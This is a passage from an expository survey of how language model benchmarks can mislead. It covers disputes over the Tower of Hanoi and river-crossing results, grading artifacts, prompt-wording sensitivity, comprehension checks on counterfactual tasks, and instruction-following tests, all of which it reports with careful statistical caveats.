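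The models had to list every move in a fixed format, and a single illegal move failed the whole answer. Accuracy fell to nearly zero as the puzzles grew, which happened at around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Past that point the models also reasoned for less time, although they were well below their output limit. Supplying the algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities and might face fundamental barriers.

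Lawsen (2025) blamed the models' failures on the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment drafted mostly by the model Claude Opus. The river crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so no answer could have passed. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the full list of moves for a large tower might not fit within a model's output limit, and one model had stopped early, writing "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

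The objection about the river crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible sizes. They pointed out that their models had mostly failed from three pairs up, even though three pairs can cross in 11 moves. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, didn't fail in the same way. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave it only solvable crossings, and it reliably solved some with 100 pairs. A boat that holds four makes any number of pairs easy, so this is less impressive than it sounds. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three.

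The output limit explains much less. Models read and write in word fragments called tokens, and the main models in the study could produce up to 64,000 of them. An early version of Lawsen's comment assumed that the models repeated the whole list of moves at every step of their reasoning, which would have used up the limit at about the puzzle size where the models began to fail. Readers pointed out that the models didn't do this. Lawsen's corrected estimate is ten tokens per move, so the answer for eight disks needs about 2,550 tokens, and answers don't exceed the limit until about 13 disks.

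Lawsen then suggested that models cut their answers short to save space. That would leave the list of moves unfinished, but Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came at around move 40 of 255.

Shorter answers didn't help the models either. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for a few moves at a time, starting a new prompt from each position it reached, and it still began to fail at about eight disks. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), Su, Marques and colleagues let two models move one disk at a time with a tool that showed them the result. The models failed on smaller towers than when they wrote out the whole solution, often because they got stuck in loops. Su and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the exact sizes mean little, but the length of the answer can't easily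 explain the result.

Lawsen's program test shows that the models could state a method. That is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks, because programs for the Tower of Hanoi appear in many textbooks and a model could have memorized one. A model that can reason could still fail to list the moves correctly, because that task mostly tests whether it can carry out a simple procedure hundreds of times without an error.

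A small, constant error rate per move is enough to make a model's score on the Tower of Hanoi collapse as disks are added. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it solves the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight, and almost never with ten.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that real errors don't follow this formula, because they aren't independent. They propose that small inaccuracies in how a model picks out the relevant parts of a long text add up until the model produces a wrong token. They gave three models an explicit algorithm for a version of the Tower of Hanoi, and accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew. The fall fitted their equation, but an equation with two adjustable numbers could probably fit many declining curves. Their test on reversing a long list is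 more telling, because accuracy fell in much the same way even though the task requires no planning.

If slips are the problem, catching them should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a separate call to a model for every move and repeated each call until one answer led by a set number of votes. Suppose again that the model is right 99% of the time, and that a move needs a lead of four votes. The chance of choosing a wrong move is then (1/99)⁴, or about one in 100 million, and a solution of a million moves has no errors 99% of the time. Their system did solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. It relied on a scaffold that split the task into single moves and held the votes, so the result shows what the whole system can do, not what a model can do alone.

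Voting works only if the right move is the most common answer. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the best strategy for the checkers puzzle and had them make one move per call. With voting, GPT-5.2 never solved the puzzle with 15 checkers on each side but solved the longer puzzle with 16 in 96% of attempts. It kept making the same mistake in a few positions. When it also looked eight moves ahead in the positions where its answers disagreed, it solved both sizes every time. Length and random slips therefore don't explain all the failures, and the models had some trouble applying even a strategy they were given.

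The reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure without tools, even when given the procedure. That part of the original claim still holds, though the evidence is better for the Tower of Hanoi than for the checkers, because the "algorithm" that Shojaee and colleagues supplied for the checkers was a trial-and-error search that left most of the work to the models. But it doesn't follow that the models couldn't reason, since people who understand long division would also make mistakes in a thousand-step calculation.

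### Right answers that fail an exact match

Even a short, correct answer can be marked wrong because of its form. *PoTRE* (2026) lists correct answers that its exact-match grader rejected, such as "7/5" for 1.4 and "Option I" for "I". In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, "the entire limb" failed because the stored answer was "entire_limb", and a range failed because the model typed a slightly longer dash than the one in the stored answer.

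*AusClinBench* gave each question both with and without the relevant policy clause, and treated an answer that was wrong both times as a failure of reasoning. These failures fell from 5.5% of the results to 2.4% after its creators inspected them, added answer options to the affected questions and reran the models. Some of that drop could come from lucky guesses, since choosing an answer is easier than producing one. But even with answer options and the clause, only two of 27 answers to one question were right.

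A harmless-looking change to the prompt can cause the same kind of loss. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) added an instruction to reason step by step to multiple-choice science questions, and scores fell sharply. The grader accepted a response only if the response or its last line began with the correct letter, so it marked "Final answer: B" wrong even when B was correct. More flexible graders recovered much of the loss and changed at most 14 of 500 answers per model from right to wrong.

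Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, measured the choice of answer separately from its form. Eight small open models sorted news items into four categories and had to reply in JSON. With one wording of the prompt, 98.6% of the replies from Qwen2.5-7B contained usable JSON. With another wording of the same instructions, 31.2% did. Yet the model's choice of category usually stayed the same. Five of the eight models kept to the format fairly well under every wording, so a single prompt could have produced a large and misleading difference between models that sorted the news about equally well. (The next section covers how much rewording changes scores on average.)

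More lenient grading can also cause errors. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a grader that took the last option mentioned anywhere in the response as the answer. If a model answered B and then explained why D was wrong, the grader recorded D. This penalized wordier models and gave a fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points. Lenient grading can also let real mistakes through. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), exact match rejects a book number that lacks the prefix "ISBN:", a harmless omission. But it also rejects "American country music artist" when the source text says only "country music artist", and in that case the model has made up the nationality.

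The choice of grader can reverse a ranking. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) compared Qwen and DeepSeek models on 150 math problems with a limit of 2,048 tokens. With a mechanical grader, DeepSeek scored 7.9 points lower than Qwen. After three other language models reviewed answers the grader had marked wrong, DeepSeek scored 6.9 points higher.

The review covered 70 of DeepSeek's 75 failures and only 24 of Qwen's 77, but this difference doesn't explain DeepSeek's lead. Of the Qwen failures, 49 had hit the token limit before giving any answer, so there was nothing to review. That leaves four Qwen failures, out of 450 answers, that could have been reviewed but weren't. Even if all four were right, DeepSeek would still lead by about six points. The result does depend on the three reviewing models being right, and nobody reviewed the answers that the mechanical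 grader had passed. It also doesn't settle which models are better at math, because DeepSeek had lost points mainly to a strict grader and Qwen to a short token limit, and Yang and Hou didn't test Qwen's math with a longer limit.

### When the format is part of the job

Programs often pass a model's output directly to another program. If the second program accepts only JSON, a sentence before the JSON may make it fail, even when the answer itself is good. Maiti and Chowdhury chose their strict format for this reason. Chen and colleagues could defend their test of GPT-4 in a similar way, since they had asked for code only and the June model added formatting marks anyway. Their test was a reasonable check of whether the output could go straight into a program, but it measured GPT-4's coding ability poorly.

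How much a formatting error should matter depends partly on how hard it is to repair. A line of code can remove formatting marks, so they shouldn't matter much to a company choosing a coding model, but a wrong field name in a large system might do damage before anyone noticed. It is also unfair to take points from a model for ignoring a format that the instructions didn't specify, and some coding benchmarks have hidden tests that check for details the task never mentions.

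A badly formatted answer may also be wrong in substance. Meyerson and colleagues discarded badly formatted replies instead of repairing them because they suspected that a model that got the format wrong was more likely to have got the move wrong too. Evaluators should therefore extract and grade malformed answers wherever possible, rather than assume they are otherwise correct, and report separately how often the format was wrong. Readers can then use the accuracy score to judge whether the model can do the math, and also use the format error rate if they have to connect the model to other software.

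## Testing many wordings of the same task

A change in a model's answer after one rewording is weak evidence of anything, since even an extra space changed the answer in Ullman's test. Before drawing a conclusion from a rewording, a researcher needs to know how much scores vary across wordings that ask for the same thing.

### The first large experiments

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with many different instructions for each. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the instructions, and people removed the faulty ones. In one task, the model had to write a word that didn't contain a given letter. Flan-T5-XL succeeded 19% of the time when the instruction asked for a word that "excludes" the letter, and 81% when it asked for a word that "lacks" it. Changing "omits" to "lacks" also raised Flan-T5-XL's score but lowered UltraLM's from 62% to 19%. A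 benchmark with a single instruction can therefore favor one model over another because of the verb in that instruction.

Mizrahi and colleagues compared how the models ranked under different instructions on 25 of the tasks, and found strong agreement on only two. On 15 tasks, they found a pair of instructions that produced mostly opposite rankings. Such a pair is limited evidence of general disagreement, because two hundred instructions make 19,900 pairs, and the worst of so many will show poor agreement even if the rankings usually agree.

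Sclar, Choi and colleagues kept the words of each prompt and changed only its layout, such as spacing, capital letters and the separators between parts (*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, 2023). On one task, this changed the accuracy of Llama 2 13B by 76 points. With ten random layouts per task, the median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 points. When either the 13B or the 70B version of Llama 2 led the other by at least two points with one layout, a different layout put the other ahead by at least two points about 14% of the time.

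### Averages, spreads and maximums

Some of the variation in scores between wordings is luck. Suppose a tester tries 20 wordings of each question on a 100-question test. Whatever the wording, the model always gets 50 questions right and 30 wrong, and has an even chance each time on each of the other 20. The expected score is 60 with every wording.

| Statistic | Typical result | What it estimates |
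|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 20 scores | 60 | The score with a wording picked at random from the same collection |
| Spread (best score minus worst) | 8 | How far the choice of wording can move the score, plus luck |
| Maximum (best score) | 64 | The score for someone who can search for a good wording, plus luck |
| Questions right with at least one wording | 70 | What the model can sometimes get right |
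| Questions right with every wording | 50 | What the model gets right dependably |

The best of the 20 wordings scores about 64 by luck, since all are equally good, and it would average 60 again on new questions. Luck matters more when the outcome is uncertain on more of the questions. If the model had a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, the best wording would typically score 69 and the worst 51.

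Luck could account for part of the early results. With ten layouts and 1,000 questions, it could produce a spread of nearly five points, which is much of the median spread Sclar and colleagues found but very little of their 76-point spread. Mizrahi and colleagues used up to 100 examples per instruction, so with 200 instructions luck could put the best one nearly 14 points above the average. But luck can't explain the gap on a rhyming task, where a model called Falcon scored 74% with its best instruction and 17% on average.

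Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the mean score across wordings for judging how robust a model is, and the maximum for developers who will build a product around one fixed instruction. They advise those developers to check the instruction they choose on fresh examples. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, show how much taking the maximum can raise a score. They reworded the prompts for 120 tasks in 26 ways and found that Llama 3 8B could gain 21.1% if it always got its best prompt, enough to overtake the 70B version. They warn that the best prompt is hard to find. The comparison with the 70B version would be fair only if both models got the same prompt search and were then tested on new examples.

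### How much of the variation comes from the grader?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% depending on the template when they read its choice off the probabilities it gave the options. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their mean, was 28 points. It fell to half a point when Gemma 2 wrote out its answers and another model compared them with the correct ones. The same change in scoring raised the average correlation between different templates' rankings of the four open models from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings.

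This comparison changed both how the model answered and how the grader marked it, so lenient grading may not fully explain the greater stability. The result on MATH, a set of competition problems, helps separate the two effects, because a program that recognized equivalent expressions produced rankings as stable as the model judge did. Bad graders, including the exact-match graders discussed earlier, can clearly make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is.

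Hua and colleagues also had people grade answers to 50 questions per benchmark, each asked with all 12 templates. On SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, 88% of the questions got the same verdict with every template. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, only 52% did. Hua and colleagues count this as further evidence that templates hardly matter, but Gemma 2 was right with some templates and wrong with others on nearly half of the GPQA questions. It was probably guessing at many of them. Rigid matching can't explain these differences, because people graded the answers. The argument that sensitivity to wording is an artifact of scoring therefore works well for averages and rankings, but less well for individual answers.

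Model judges are sensitive to wording too. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026) reworded the instructions they gave to five judging models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.89 when the judges repeated their work with the same instructions, but averaged 0.40 across reworded ones. Even when the judges had a correct answer to compare with, agreement averaged only 0.47. Those judges rated answers from 1 to 5, whereas Hua and colleagues' judges only had to decide whether an answer matched. Hua and colleagues also tried two different judges on ARC-Challenge and got nearly the same scores, so the judges' sensitivity to wording probably affects their result less than it affects ratings of qualities such as how interesting a conversation is.

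### Steady averages and changing answers

Later studies mostly find that rewording questions changes a model's average score only a little, even though it changes many individual answers. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models five paraphrases of each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks. The models' rankings barely changed, but most models scored lower on the paraphrases, and on average a model's answer varied with the wording on 15% to 30% of questions. Among the larger models, the more accurate ones were also more consistent.

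The lower scores might mean that models had memorized the original questions, as Lunardi and colleagues suggest, or that the model-written paraphrases were slightly worse questions. The first and fifth paraphrases produced the same average accuracy, which shows that they were equally good but doesn't show that they were as good as the originals.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) checked their paraphrases more carefully. Across 13 models, average accuracy typically moved by no more than five points. But for some models, the result with the original wording differed from the most common result across wordings on more than 20% of questions. GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the original GSM8K problems and averaged 89.7% across wordings, but its most common answer to each problem was right 93.6% of the time. A few faulty paraphrases could produce that pattern.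 In a human check, annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of paraphrases had exactly the same meaning as the original, so up to 8% may not have. Stricter checks left the general conclusions unchanged, but a four-point drop is small enough for bad paraphrases to matter.

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) avoided this problem by leaving each question unchanged and putting 10,000 tokens of invented words in front of it. GPT-5.5's average accuracy moved by less than one point on each of the four benchmarks. To measure the effect on individual questions, they asked each one 20 times with the invented words and 20 times without. If a model gets a question right half the time, its accuracy will differ between two such sets by about 13 points on average by chance, so they estimated the effect of chance and subtracted it.

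On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, GPT-5.4's overall accuracy fell by 2.1 points. After the correction, its accuracy still moved up or down by 4.6 points on a typical question and fell by 26 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. GPT-5.5 was steadier, with corresponding changes of 2.4 and 10 points. Both models answered without extended reasoning. Even a little reasoning made GPT-5.4 much more stable, although its accuracy still fell sharply on some questions.

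Zhang and colleagues also had a language model classify the errors on questions where GPT-5.4's accuracy had changed by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, solving the wrong problem made up 21% of the errors that disappeared when the invented words were in the prompt, but 6% of the errors that appeared. Meaningless text apparently prevented some misreadings. If a longer, clearer prompt seems to prevent a misreading, the researcher should check whether meaningless text of the same length does too.

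*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* (2026) studies models that score how well a robot has carried out an instruction. Larger models within a family tended to be more sensitive to the wording of the instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 more robust to changes in wording but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less robust.

### Comparing a meaningful change with a paraphrase

Because harmless changes to a question can change a model's answers, the effect of a meaningful change has to be compared with a baseline. Suppose a researcher alters one detail in each of 100 puzzles, and a model's result changes on 18 of them, from right to wrong or the reverse. A paraphrase that changes as many words but keeps the meaning changes the result on 12, and repeating the original questions changes it on 7. Most of the 18 changes are then not evidence that the altered detail mattered. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends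 using a paraphrase of matched size as the baseline and likens it to a placebo. In Pi and colleagues' ice-cream story, replacing "transparent" with "see-through" was such a paraphrase, and its lack of effect on GPT-4 makes the later improvement more convincing.

Repeating a test with its original wording is a weaker comparison, but it can still show that much of a new wording's apparent effect would have occurred anyway. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) tested two changes to the instructions given to the model that acts as judge in the Arena-Hard benchmark. Rerunning the judge with its original instructions changed about four fifths as many verdicts as one of the new instructions did, and three quarters as many as the other.

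Rewording a question usually changes a model's answers more than repeating it does. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave four models seven wordings of each question and collected five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 comparisons, two answers were more likely to be one right and one wrong if they came from different wordings than if they came from the same wording. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, this happened in 17.2% of pairs from different wordings and 6.6% of pairs from the same wording. A researcher who compares an altered puzzle only with repeated runs of the original will therefore attribute to the alteration effects that any rewording would have had.

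### Profiles instead of single scores

Two models with the same mean score can differ in dependability. In the same paper, Faghih and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost equal mean scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Llama 3 was ten points better at answering all five wordings of a question correctly, while Llama 3.1 was nine points better at answering at least one correctly. Llama 3.1 is therefore the better choice for someone who can check answers and try again, but someone who can't is better off with Llama 3.

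*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) applies the same idea to a single rule of logic. Its puzzles describe people standing in a line, with statements like "Amy is in front of Bob", and ask whether one person is in front of another. The line can have from four to 1,024 people, but the rule stays the same. Each puzzle has a second version, which turns some of the statements around ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles them. Jiang and Zhai report how often a model gets both versions right, both wrong, or only one right.

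With four people, GPT-4.1 got both versions right 97% of the time. With 1,024 people, its average accuracy was 73%, but it got both right on only 56.8% of the pairs, both wrong on 10.5%, and one right on 32.7%. (Coin flips would give 25%, 25% and 50%.) Jiang and Zhai also tested shuffling alone, which changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Turning all the statements around lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by another nine points, so the phrasing had an effect in addition to that of the order.

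By their standard, a model has the competence only if it answers every version correctly at every size. This is very strict, since one mistake among thousands of puzzles is enough to fail, and people would fail too. GPT-5.4 came close with high reasoning effort, averaging above 99% on both versions with up to 1,024 people. In a separate test with 2,048 people, it scored 94% on one version and 65% on the other, but those puzzles also presented the statements differently, so length may not explain the lower scores. Passing also wouldn't prove much about a model's ability to follow long chains of reasoning. The questions are always about the two ends of the line, so a model can answer by finding the one statement that mentions Amy.

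Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that a profile doesn't identify the cause of a failure. It sometimes offers a clue. When they replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1 answered yes to 78% of the original versions, though yes was the correct answer to only half. But the model could have tended to say yes because it misunderstood the statements or because it lost track of them and guessed.

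Flan-T5-XL may have scored 19% with "excludes" because it misread the word as "includes", because it understood the instruction but couldn't think of a suitable word, or because it wrote a whole sentence and the grader rejected it. Testing another hundred instructions would show how unusual the 19% was, but not which of these happened, and an average of the scores would give even less information.

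## Checking whether the task was understood

A tester who suspects a misreading can use a comprehension check, which is a separate question about the instruction. Someone who understood the task will probably get it right and someone who misread the task will get it wrong, whether or not they can do the task.

### What experimenters ask people

Experiments on people usually include several safeguards of this kind. In a practice trial, participants try an easy example and then see the solution. An attention check is a trivial question placed among the real ones, such as which word in a list is a vegetable.

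In 2009 Daniel Oppenheimer, Tom Meyvis and Nicolas Davidenko published a check on whether people read instructions. The page appeared to ask which sports the participant played, but the text above said to ignore the question and click on the title. Many people picked sports anyway. Participants also answered a question about how much they would pay for a beer from either a fancy hotel or a run-down grocery store. Those who passed the check would clearly pay more at the hotel, as people had in earlier studies, but those who failed showed no reliable difference. In a second experiment, the researchers made people who failed try again until they passed, and their later answers resembled everyone else's.

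These checks catch people who aren't reading, but someone can read every word and still misunderstand the task. Studies of children come closer to testing understanding. Danovitch and Noles leave out any child who answers incorrectly before the bear moves the counters. False-belief studies, including Strachan and colleagues', ask about the plain facts of the story as well as about beliefs.

### Adding in base 11 and base 9

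Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, applied comprehension checks to language models. They changed a rule in each of 11 tasks, such as addition, chess and drawing. A model that did badly under the new rule might lack a general method, or it might have ignored the change and used the old rule. To distinguish these explanations, the check had to be much easier than the task and have different answers under the old and new rules.

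In one prompt, the model has to add 59 and 37 in base 11, where the digit A stands for ten. Nine plus seven is sixteen, which is written as 15 in base 11, so the answer is 95 instead of the base-10 answer, 96. To check whether the model understood the task, it is also asked which number comes after 11A. A model is unlikely to give the correct answer, 120, unless it has understood the rule about A.

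When told to work step by step, GPT-4 got 98% of two-digit sums right in base 10 but 39% in base 9, which has no digit 9. It passed 90% of the base-9 checks, however, and Wu and colleagues concluded that the model relied partly on methods that worked only in base 10.

The 90% score is weaker evidence that GPT-4 understood the task than it seems. Half of the check questions used numbers ending in 0, which have the same answer in both bases (21 comes after 20 in each), so a model that ignored the instruction would score 50%. Two of the other models, Claude and PaLM-2, scored 48% and 54%. If all of GPT-4's errors were in the other half, it passed only 80% of the questions that could detect a misreading. But even if it also misread the base on 20% of the sums, misreading can't explain most of the drop, because its 39% accuracy means it got fewer than half of the remaining 80% right.

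Solved examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's base-9 score to 67% with two examples and 88% with 16. The examples showed how to carry digits, so they may have taught GPT-4 the method or just shown it when to use a method it already had. Either way, the ability to give the number after 28 in base 9 had not been enough for GPT-4 to carry correctly in a sum.

A single answer can also show that a model understood an instruction but did not fully carry it out. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write code that draws a house with a line at the top, but with the whole picture upside down. They included the line to check whether GPT-4 had understood the instruction to flip the picture. In some pictures, GPT-4 correctly put the line at the bottom but left the house upright, applying the instruction only to the easier part.

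Failing a check can also mislead. In another task, the models had to find the subject and verb of English sentences rearranged to put the object first and the subject last. The check asked them to restore short sentences to normal order, for example by changing "john saw anna" to "anna saw john". Without an instruction to think step by step, Claude passed 99% of the checks and got 59% of the main task right. With that instruction, it passed 8% of the checks but got 62% of the main task right. The check had its own difficulty because the short sentences were already good English, and Claude had often just copied them. A tester who trusted the check would have concluded that Claude didn't understand the changed word order, even though it was using that rule in the main task.

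### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

Checks also played a large part in the dispute over letter puzzles and reasoning by analogy. In the original 2023 study, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu compared GPT-3 with 57 students on puzzles such as "abcd goes to abce, so ijkl goes to what?" Most people answer "ijkm".

Damian Hodel and Jevin West suspected that GPT-3 had done well by reproducing familiar sequences. In *Response* (2023), they gave it prompts containing a made-up alphabet in which *n* comes after *t* and *s* comes after *c*. If "bfzt" changes to "bfzn", then "pdic" should change to "pdis". GPT-3 did much worse than people on most of these puzzles. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found much the same in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, and people's scores in that study stayed high with altered alphabets.

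In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) tested their explanation that the models had failed at counting positions. They used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Unprompted, it used code to look up the positions and did about as well as people. Ordinary GPT-4 did significantly worse.

Some of the improvement in this comparison may have come from reasoning rather than code, because the prompt for ordinary GPT-4 told it to give only the answer, while the other version could reason at length first. A little evidence suggests that the code itself mattered. On ten puzzles that involved skipping a letter, GPT-4 got nine wrong when it didn't use code to measure the gap, and got the tenth right when it did.

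The remaining errors suggest another problem, which is that a puzzle's example can fit more than one rule. GPT-4 with code failed 50 of 120 puzzles, but 23 of its wrong answers followed a different rule that also fit the example. In one puzzle, "xklyw" goes to "xylkw". The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the made-up alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. Nothing in the puzzle rules out the swap, but the answer key includes only the answer from sorting. A similar share of people's errors also followed alternative rules. Such answers are poor evidence that a person or model can't reason by analogy.

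In a longer paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) denied that the puzzles required counting. To see that "pdic" should become "pdis", a solver needs to know which letter comes after *c*, but not that *c* is the 24th letter. As a comprehension check, they gave each model the strange alphabet and a letter, and asked which letter came next or before. Even for letters that had moved, GPT-4 was right 100% of the time about the next letter and 97% of the time about the one before. Yet across all the alphabets, it solved 45% of the simplest puzzles, compared with 75% for people. On harder puzzles, people did badly too.

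The check is good evidence that GPT-4 understood the alphabet and could find a letter's neighbor, which is all that "pdic" requires. It is weaker evidence about puzzles that skip a letter, where counting is a more plausible obstacle. The check also gives away the relation by asking for "the next letter", while the puzzle requires the solver to notice it. Webb and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could do this, since it explained the rule accurately when it answered correctly. Both sides' results are consistent with GPT-4 being able to find the rule when it could work through the problem first, but often failing when it had to answer immediately.

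Letting GPT-4 reason at length without code would have tested this, but neither side tried it. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately kept their prompts short because the original claim was about solving new problems without preparation. A later section discusses whether supplying code counts as help. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* reports that both children and adults transferred the puzzles to unfamiliar symbols more easily than the models it tested. All of these models are now long out of date.

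Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether models understood a task in which the solver fills in the missing entry in a grid of digits. When they moved the gap from its usual place in the bottom right corner, the accuracy of both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 fell from 81% to 48%, while people did slightly better than before. They also asked the models where the gap was, and GPT-4 answered correctly nine times out of nine and GPT-3.5 six times. Nine questions are very few, but GPT-3.5 should have lost more accuracy than GPT-4 if trouble finding the gap had caused the drop.

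### Giving people and models the same instructions

People in these studies got more preparation than the models. Lewis and Mitchell's participants tried an example and saw its solution before they started. To see whether this mattered, the researchers gave the models a prompt modeled on the human instructions, with a solved example. All three GPT models did better with a shorter prompt that had no example, so the extra preparation probably doesn't explain people's lead.

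In Andrew Lampinen's study of nested sentences, the models did as well as trained people once the prompt included a few examples. Lampinen also reanalyzed the earlier human data and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

Researchers can also be wrong about what people do with an instruction. Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick found that models did about as well with irrelevant or misleading instructions as with proper ones, and doubted that models understood instructions the way people do. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) tested what that comparison assumed about people. The task was to say whether a sentence follows from a passage.

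In one irrelevant version, the words "Single-family zoning is bad" come between a passage saying that La Scala is in Milan and the question "La Scala opera house is located in Milan, Italy?" In one misleading version, the passage says that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe. The instruction is to judge whether the passage shares many words with the sentence "A Female rabbit is called a buck". The answer is yes, but someone who ignores the instruction and judges whether the sentence follows from the passage will say no. The researchers chose every misleading item so that the two readings had opposite answers.

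The table gives the median percentage of answers that were correct for the underlying task. In the misleading column, a low score means the solver followed the instruction.

| Solver | Proper instruction | Irrelevant | None | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78 | 76 | 73 | 27 |
| GPT-4 | 92 | 71 | 67 | 30 |
| GPT-3.5 | 83 | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Flan-T5 | 92 | 54 | 50 | 80 |
| T0++ | 83 | 71 | 79 | 60 |

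People did almost as well with a remark about zoning as with a proper instruction, so a model that does the same hasn't shown that it failed to understand. With misleading instructions (last column), people and GPT-4 mostly did what was asked, though GPT-4's scores varied a lot from one instruction to another. The other three models mostly judged whether the sentence followed. Someone who graded only the underlying task would have ranked Flan-T5 first here, because it ignored the misleading instructions most often.

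### Small models that give the usual answer

*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, July 2026) tested this habit in newer models. The study gave five sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 ordinary questions with unusual instructions. The models had to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to a math problem. Using only questions each model could answer normally, the researchers measured how often it still gave the normal answer when told not to.

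The table gives this failure rate, in percent, averaged over three wordings of each instruction. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Model size | Reading questions | Science questions | Film reviews | Math word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96 | 80 | 94 | 61 |
| 2 | 98 | 92 | 84 | 24 |
| 4 | 81 | 36 | 37 | 25 |
| 9 | 25 | 20 | 50 | 4 |
| 27 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 6 |

When told to pick a wrong answer to a reading question, the smallest models nearly always picked the right one, while the largest rarely did. For models in between, the results depended heavily on how the instruction was worded. On a set of sentences from financial news, the model with 9 billion parameters failed 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. It must have almost always followed at least one wording and almost always failed to follow another.

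The math column may overstate how often the small models follow the instruction. If the answer is 12, a model should return 24. The study counts 12 as a failure but not 30, though a model that returns 30 hasn't followed the instruction either. This problem doesn't arise for film reviews, because there are only two possible answers.

The failures may not all be misreadings. Farajidizaji and Raina turned off extended reasoning, and for multiple-choice questions they read the answer from the probabilities of the letters A to D, so the model had to find the right option and avoid it without writing anything down. A small model might understand the instruction but be unable to do both steps at once. They acknowledge that their measure doesn't show why a model fails. It would help to check comprehension separately by telling the model that the right answer is B, repeating the instruction, and asking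 which letters it may now choose.

### Accuracy among those who pass

When each task has its own check, a tester can set aside the tasks the model didn't understand and work out how well it did on the rest:

accuracy among passes = (tasks where the model passed the check and solved the task) ÷ (tasks where it passed the check)

Farajidizaji and Raina's failure rate has the same form but reverses the roles. They select the questions a model can solve and then measure whether it follows the instruction. Wu and colleagues couldn't apply the formula to addition because their checks and sums were separate questions, so they could compare only the two overall rates.

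The formula tends to overestimate skill, because the tasks a model understands are often easier for it to solve. Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard tasks. If the model understood every task, it would solve 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, so its true skill rate on the whole test is 60%.

| Tasks | Number | Check passed | Passed and solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 40 | 36 |
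| Hard | 50 | 20 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 42 |

The raw score of 42% is too low, and the accuracy among passes, 42 out of 60 or 70%, is too high because the check removed mostly hard tasks. The tester can correct this by calculating accuracy separately for easy and hard tasks and averaging the two, weighted by their shares of the original tasks, which gives 60%. This works only if the tester can tell which tasks are hard and if, among tasks of the same difficulty, passing the check is unrelated to skill.

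When the participants are human, checking whether they understood the task filters out people as well as tasks. Someone who fails an attention check may also be worse at the task, so removing them can raise the human average that a model has to match. Lewis and Mitchell rejected only four of 263 participants in their letter study, too few to matter much. Webson and colleagues excluded 93 people for answering too fast. That is reasonable if they weren't reading, but some hasty readers would presumably also have ignored the misleading instructions.

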